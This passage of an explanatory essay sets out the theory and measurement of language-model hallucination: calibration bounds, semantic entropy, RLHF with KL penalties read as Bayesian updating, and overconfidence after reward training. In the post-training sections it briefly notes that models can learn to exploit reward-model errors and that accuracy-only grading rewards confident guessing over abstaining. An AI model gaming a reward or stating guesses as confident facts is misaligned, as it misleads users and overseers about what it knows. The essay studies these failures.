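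In general, the lower bound on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that picks a random statement from the training data 70% of the time and a random unseen statement the other 30%. It is almost perfectly calibrated and states falsehoods at most 30% of the time. It would also be useless as a language model, so good calibration does not guarantee a useful model.

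The bound holds for every learning algorithm, including one that averages perfectly over all possible weights. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that sampled its text from the posterior predictive would state false birthdays at about the same rate, so uncertainty about θ is not needed to explain these errors.

### Which facts does the bound cover?

Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would get about half of such statements wrong. But publishers, libraries and other authors mention most books and articles several times, so the missing mass for references should be small. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up.

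Those errors must have another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity. One example is the painter from the earlier sections, whose month of birth appeared in one document but didn't fit into the weights. Errors of this kind add to those from the missing mass, so the true rate of false statements can be much higher than the bound.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models make more false statements when a larger share of facts appear only once in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, they trained simple models on 10,000 lines of film data, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the lines repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lines that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

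This fits the bound, because miscalibration rose too. But the models generated each item from only the one before it, so a film's year depended only on its genre. Such a model mixes up facts it has seen, which may explain some of the rise. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so the share of facts seen once can't be used to predict a particular model's error rate.

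Researchers have deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the facts it has learned, which leaves less probability for statements outside the training data. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, but these results suggest that removing all of them may lead models to make more false statements.

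### Prompts and "I don't know"

Users usually ask for a particular person's birthday, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to cover both by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

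error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

The same formula holds with prompts if |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

In the unseen birthday example, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for all the errors and incorrect for all the valid statements, so its error rate on the test is 1/2. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The model actually generates wrong dates at a rate of 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

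Miscalibration, in the simpler sense used here, is the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often real text does. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to keep this difference small. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities a little would lower its log loss. A model at a minimum of the loss can't have such an improvement left, provided its weights can express the change.

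For arbitrary facts, the bound again depends on the share that appear only once in training, this time excluding examples where the answer was "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples contain a birthday that appears only once, then with 99% confidence, a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. This guarantee is stronger than the one the earlier theorem gave for birthdays.

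The bound still holds when a model can abstain, because a calibrated model generates "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in its training text. People rarely write documents to say that they don't know a painter's birthday. Kalai and Vempala also point out that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training documents contain no such retractions.

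The comparison with judging also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. An old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model gets at least half of these cases wrong, however much data it has. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

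### Would giving up calibration help?

In both bounds, the minimum rate of false statements falls as miscalibration rises, but a badly calibrated model can be just as wrong. For example, if a model answers "1 January" for everybody whose birthday it hasn't seen, its miscalibration is almost 1 and the bound falls to about zero, but 364 of every 365 answers are still false.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, therefore look for a simpler condition. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that was not in its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that never innovates never states a falsehood. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse nearly holds, whether or not the model is calibrated. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. Then, with probability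 at least 1 − δ,

false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

If there are 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and an innovation rate of 0.3, then with 90% confidence, at least 29.7% of the model's output is false.

This result needs only half of the regularity assumption. Unseen statements must be equally likely to be true, but they can differ in how often documents are expected to make them. Kalai and Vempala also have a bound for this case, but its error term grows with the number of training documents. In the example just given, that term exceeds 0.3 from the thirtieth document on. Das and Srivastava show that no amount of data would solve the problem for a model that keeps innovating at the same rate, even though this bound weakens as documents are added.

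The paper also proves a weaker bound, which holds with a higher probability, 1 − K/|U|, or 99.9% in the example. Under this bound, the rate of false statements is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it lands on false ones because they are the great majority. If it concentrates its probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model has no information for choosing a true one.

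The bound based on innovation is strong, but much of its strength comes from the assumption. If a model says new things and can't tell the true ones from the false ones, it isn't surprising that most of them are false. The bound becomes much weaker when translated back into missing mass. With a missing mass of 0.3, the new bound for a calibrated model in the same example is only about 0.03%, because the missing mass also gets divided by K + 1. A useful figure still requires Kalai and Vempala's full assumptions.

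The assumption also rules out the kind of novelty that people want from language models. A model that has read "Dana's parent is Ines" and writes that Ines's child is Dana has produced a new statement without introducing a falsehood. Das and Srivastava acknowledge a related limitation. This framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the documents could produce it, so a true statement that no document would contain counts as a hallucination.

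The experiment doesn't establish how far the result extends. It used small word-counting models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and one human judge and four language models rated the output. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts that the judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each text could be a review, so they were mostly detecting implausible content. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fluent statements that are false.

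### Calibrated about what?

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper can suggest that a model with accurate confidence must make things up. Whether this is true depends on what the model's probabilities are about.

Calibration can be measured on individual tokens. In a sentence such as "She was born on 14 June 1871", a model may be rightly confident about "born" and "on" while the date is a pure guess. A model can also be well calibrated on tokens and still write nonsense. Kalai and Vempala note that old models based on three-word sequences were naturally calibrated in this sense, but hallucination was hardly a problem because most of what they wrote was gibberish.

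In their theorem, Kalai and Vempala calculate a claim's probability by adding up the probabilities of all its wordings. They call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with probability z appear in real text with average frequency z. This is hard to measure for a large language model because a claim can have an enormous number of wordings.

Even at the level of claims, this kind of calibration compares the model's probabilities with how often documents make a claim. Einstein's birthday may appear in one document in a million, although nobody doubts the date. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability in a language model's target distribution means "typical, not correct". Calibration in the everyday sense instead compares probabilities with how often claims are true. Someone can be perfectly calibrated in that sense by giving each possible birthday of the painter a probability of 1/365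 and declining to name one.

Accurate beliefs don't force a model to state falsehoods. The bounds apply to a model that has to produce novel claims as often as real documents do. A model that responds "I don't know" whenever a birthday is missing from its training data doesn't match that frequency. In the ten-document example, its miscalibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense is at least 0.3, which lowers their bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, although grading that rewards guessing can make them persist through later training.

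A model can also avoid some false statements by looking facts up. A database built from the training data D can supply a birthday that the weights don't retain, but a birthday that never appeared in D has to come from another source. Kalai and colleagues give counting letters as an example of a task where search doesn't help.

### Asking the same question again

To abstain when it should, a model has to detect when it is guessing. One possible method is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, whereas a model that had learned the date would probably have repeated it.

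*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) develops a way to measure confabulation, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. Correct answers also vary, but in their wording. The ordinary entropy of the model's output counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as disagreement, even though they mean the same thing.

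The semantic entropy method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Another language model, or a smaller purpose-built tool, checks whether two answers imply each other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups. Ten answers that all name Paris form one group, so their entropy is zero. Ten different birthdays form ten groups, and if the groups are weighted equally, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This is far below the true 8.5 bits, but still high enough to flag the answers as unreliable.

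Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and school mathematics, using open models from 2023 with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where random scores would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average and ordinary entropy 0.691. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

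The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and reported a confabulation. Longer texts need more preparation, because two versions of a biography may cover different topics. For 21 short biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

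The posterior hallucination rate of Jesson and colleagues follows more directly from the Bayesian account. It applies to prompts that consist of worked examples, such as news items labelled by topic, followed by a new item. The hidden situation w is the rule that connects items to labels. Jesson and colleagues call a response a hallucination if it would be unlikely for someone who knew w. They then average over the rules that the examples leave open:

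posterior hallucination rate = ∫ P(response is unlikely given w) p(w | examples) dw

The response comes from the model's ordinary forecast, which has to be made without knowing w.

A language model doesn't output p(w | examples), so Jesson and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem, which links long runs of examples to hypotheses. They have the model generate more examples and add them to the prompt, which commits the model to one version of the rule. Then they check whether a response to the original prompt is still likely under the extended one, and repeat the process with newly generated examples.

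Cai and colleagues compared two coins. One always lands on the same unknown side, so a response drawn from the original 50/50 forecast contradicts the imagined run half the time, and the rate is 1/2. The other is fair, so neither response is ever unlikely, and the rate is zero. The method can therefore distinguish ignorance from harmless variety, which semantic entropy can't do when a question has several right answers.

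In tests on artificial curves with a known rule, the estimates followed the true hallucination rate closely but were somewhat too low, especially with many examples. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was then tested on six language tasks. The estimate was close to the model's actual error rate on three of them, including sentiment and news topics. It was not close on the other three, which involved medical questions and logical implication, and on which the model did little better than guessing.

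To match the error rate, Jesson and colleagues had to count all but the most probable responses as "unlikely". Their method also assumes that the model's imagined examples are good posterior samples, and experiments by Falck and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Jesson and colleagues reply that those tests were stringent and that the Bayesian view can be useful in practice even if a model doesn't pass them. Their results support this for tasks the model can already do.

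### Errors that every sample repeats

Both methods compare a model's output only with more output from the same model. Suppose most of the training text about a topic repeats a misconception, and the model gives the same false answer ten times. All ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. The posterior hallucination rate has the same problem, because a model that has learned the wrong rule will generate examples that follow it. In Bayesian terms, the model's posterior is concentrated on a false hypothesis, and sampling from it again adds no new evidence.

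Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and exclude consistent errors from their definition of confabulation. Their tests still counted every wrong answer, including those the method was not meant to find. They argue that 0.790 is therefore a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, and that arbitrary errors must make up a large part of these models' mistakes.

Resampling is almost ideally suited to a birthday missing from the training data, as long as the model spreads probability across dates as evenly as it should. If the model had accidentally associated the painter's surname with a date, like the association with June described earlier, it would repeat that date and both methods would miss the error.

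## Does the account survive post-training?

The bounds in the previous section apply to base models, which only predict text. Assistants have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model on example conversations and then on preferences or rewards. Mathematically, the result can still be a Bayesian update of the base model. But the evidence in that update is whatever people or programs reward, which can be a poor guide to what is true.

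### From predicting text to earning rewards

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, still uses log loss, so the model still learns to predict text, but the text now comes from writers who are trying to give good answers. In the earlier biased-coin example, writers who want to be right always guess heads, so a perfect predictor of those writers gives "heads" a probability of 1. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that data made up of best guesses have this effect even under ordinary language-model training.

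The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that the answers it samples get higher rewards. If p(x) is the model's probability of giving answer x to some prompt and r(x) is the reward for that answer, the expected reward is

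Σ p(x) r(x), summed over x

Expected reward is highest when the best answer has all the probability. If one author in five writes "Sydney" as Australia's capital, log loss heavily penalises a model that almost always answers "Canberra", but expected reward doesn't penalise it at all, provided "Canberra" gets the highest reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this outcome "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and programming in which reward training made text less varied and less fluent. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because the best strategy would still be to give the same top-scoring answer every time.

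### A penalty that makes reward act like evidence

Developers usually discourage collapse by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to answer x. Training then maximises

Σ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define a target distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

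where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log [p*(x)/p₀(x)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, the terms with p₀ cancel, leaving

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so the best possible model is p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

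The target has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z rescales the result. Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of the second answer by e (about 2.7), and its probability rises to 0.54. With β = 0.2, it multiplies the odds by e⁵ (about 148), and the probability rises to 0.98. The first answer remains six times as likely as the third in both cases, because they earn the same reward.

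Banning some answers outright is the limiting case in which their reward is minus infinity. The target is then the original distribution conditioned exactly on avoiding those answers, unlike with token-by-token truncation. Sampling from the original model and discarding every forbidden answer gives the same distribution, and Korbak and colleagues regard this filtering as another way to sample from the posterior.

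"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" presents the main advantage of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of target from the attempt to reach it. A trained model can go wrong because the reward describes the wrong target, or because the network can't match a good one. The paper acknowledges that its account is preliminary. The account gives little guidance on choosing training settings, and doesn't explain why one group found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

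### Is it an update about the world?

The formula updates a distribution over answers according to the reward each answer earns. This would also be an update about the world only if exp(r(x)/β) were proportional to the probability of the evidence given that x is the true answer.

Suppose a checker examines only the second of the three answers and approves it. It approves 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, so its approval should multiply the odds that the second answer is true by nine. If the prior probabilities were good estimates, the posterior should be 0.79. Training with a reward of 1 for the approved answer gives this result if β is about 0.46. With β = 0.2, the same reward raises the probability to 0.98, which would be justified only if the approval were much stronger evidence than it is.

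The usual procedure does not set β by measuring how reliable the checkers are. Hubinger and colleagues note that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while training without a penalty treats the reward as absolute truth. They add that in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The stopping point then largely determines how far the model moves, as β otherwise would, and the final distribution may not match p* exactly.

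The reward can also favor a wrong answer. Suppose the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, but the raters believe that Sydney is the capital and reward only that answer. With β = 0.2, the same calculation as before raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.97, so the trained model is almost always wrong. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a reward model imperfectly represents human preferences, and that models can learn to exploit its errors. In two studies they cite, raters agreed with each other on which answer was better only 68% and 72% of the time.

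### Calibration before and after

Reward training can make a model overconfident even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model can't tell many questions apart, and the first of three possible answers is right for 60% of them, the second for 30% and the third for 10%. The model is calibrated if it gives the answers these probabilities. If training then gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the three answers earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on average. With β = 0.2, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

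Training has raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 46% to 56%. But the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.89, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model has learned to choose its best guess more often, but has not learned anything that would help it tell the questions apart.

In the best-known early measurement, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct, but they matched less well afterwards. OpenAI published histograms of the results in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint.

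Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is a single token, a correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, much as the semantic entropy method does. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct.

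Over 650 experiments tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though less accurate.

This is surprising because pretraining never measures how confident a model is in a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, much as Kalai and colleagues do for base models. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, moving 10 percentage points to the alternatives would lower the expected log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Training should already have made this correction if the network can easily learn it.

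The model has to adjust its first token accordingly, so before it starts writing it must have some information about which answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier. They also prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left, but it is only a plausible assumption that training finds all the easy improvements.

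This explanation doesn't cover training on rewards, and many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one with only supervised fine-tuning, which also uses log loss, were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. This method trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The comparison supports the idea that the training objective affects calibration, although it covers only a single family of fairly small models.

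Written reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics problems, even in base models, but there it made the models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but it often made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would warrant. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem, so the mechanism that keeps direct answers calibrated no longer applies.

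### When every sample agrees

These changes affect any method that estimates uncertainty from repeated samples. In the example with three answers, the calibrated model has only a 0.6% chance of giving the first answer ten times in a row. After reward training, the chance is 31%. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and someone who saw them would reasonably conclude that the model had learned the fact, but the answer would still be wrong for 40% of such questions.

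A quirk in the reward model can make a language model confident without evidence. Suppose a base model assigns probability 1/12 to each month as the painter's birth month, and the reward model scores "June" one point higher than the others. With β = 0.2, training raises the probability of "June" to 0.93. Repeated sampling from the base model would have given varied answers, showing that it was guessing, but the trained model usually answers "June".

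The direction of the KL divergence may contribute to the loss of variety. Reward training minimises KL(p ‖ p*), whereas pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model. Suppose two answers are equally good and the target gives each a probability of 1/2. If the model always gives the same one, KL(p ‖ p*) is one bit, but KL(p* ‖ p) is infinite because the model gives the other answer zero probability. A network that can't match the target exactly may therefore drop valid answers with only a small increase in KL(p ‖ p*). This direction also discourages implausible content, for the reason given earlier.

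Korbak and colleagues also describe a method that minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the target to the model, and gets comparable results. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user needs only the best translation or summary. It lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and choosing an output that agrees with many other samples often gives better results than choosing the single most probable one.

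Written reasoning can mislead these methods in the opposite way. Suppose the most common answer appears in only 60% of the samples, but answers with that level of agreement are nearly always right. Repeated sampling will then flag reliable answers as doubtful, because the variation comes from mistakes in individual attempts, and taking the most common answer removes most of them. In both cases variation is a poor guide to the model's ignorance, so anyone who uses repeated samples needs to check how well one reflects the other for the particular model and style of answer.

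### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. To explain why models still guess confidently, they look at how developers evaluate them.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher whenever c is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is true however accurate the model's beliefs are, because the grading affects how the model should act on its posterior.

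Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

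Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. One abstains on those 40 and the other guesses:

| Grading | Points lost per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

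The guessing model makes 30 errors but still scores higher when only accuracy counts. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

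Some school examinations deduct points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. A single model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence meets the one stated. They call this behavioural calibration, and it would be easier to check than probabilities over every possible wording of an answer.

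The same penalties could serve as training rewards, and the formula for p* shows how much they could matter. Suppose a base model answers "I don't know" 1% of the time when a user asks for the painter's birthday, and spreads the other 99% evenly over 365 dates. If training with β = 0.2 rewards only accuracy, the share of abstentions falls slightly below 1%, because each date earns 1/365 of a point on average. Adding a penalty of 1 for errors raises the share to 59%, and a penalty of 3 raises it above 99.9%, although the model has the same information about the painter in all three cases.

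The calculation of expected scores is hard to dispute, but Kalai and colleagues don't test how much of the hallucination in real assistants comes from grading. Benchmarks influence training only indirectly, and developers can reward abstention in training regardless of what public benchmarks measure. They also leave open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

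Post-training can also teach a model to update its beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) created the flight recommendation task and the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined. They simulated 624 users with different preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and tested the assistant's recommendations on new sets of flights after each of five rounds.

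An ideal Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most ordinary language models hardly improved after the first round. The best of the eight tested, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds, and human participants reached 47% on a subset of the users. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds didn't help much. Models with no post-training also did poorly, so instruction training can't explain why the others failed to update.

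Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models in the two ways described in the first section, either on the correct answers or on the recommendations of the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. These are the percentages of correct recommendations after five rounds:

| Model | Original | Taught with correct answers | Taught by the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
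| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right. A teacher that is always right bases its answers on the user's preferences, which aren't in the model's input. After one round, two users may have made the same choice and still want different flights next time, so the correct answers are partly random given that input. The Bayesian assistant recommends the same flight to both users, because it uses only information the model also has. With unlimited examples, a model could average out this randomness, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per user.

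Qiu and colleagues got similar results with direct preference optimisation, the method that left Mistral 7B overconfident in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. A preference-based method can therefore teach a model to use evidence well if the preferred answers come from a good reasoner. But Qiu and colleagues measured which flight the model recommended, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured how confident the model was. A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

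*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that models trained only on flights also got better at recommending hotels and real products from an online shop. Van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that the models learned general principles of Bayesian inference. In support of this, the trained models gave more weight to choices that revealed more about a user's preferences. But some of the transfer could have a simpler explanation, such as the models learning to use the user's earlier choices. Filbry and colleagues found that some newer models can also carry out Bayesian calculations in written reasoning without such training.

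Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the Bayes-trained version of Gemma also better reflected the uncertainty of its teacher, a Bayesian assistant. When it recommended the wrong flight, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. For the version taught with correct answers, these figures were 48% and 26%. The spread of probabilities over the three flights also correlated more closely with the assistant's in the Bayes-trained version (0.61) than in the version taught with correct answers (0.30).

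Even so, the Bayes-trained model put more probability on its chosen flight than the assistant did. Its training should produce this, because the examples contained the assistant's recommendations but not its probabilities. A perfect predictor of those recommendations would give the chosen flight a probability of 1 even when the assistant barely preferred it.
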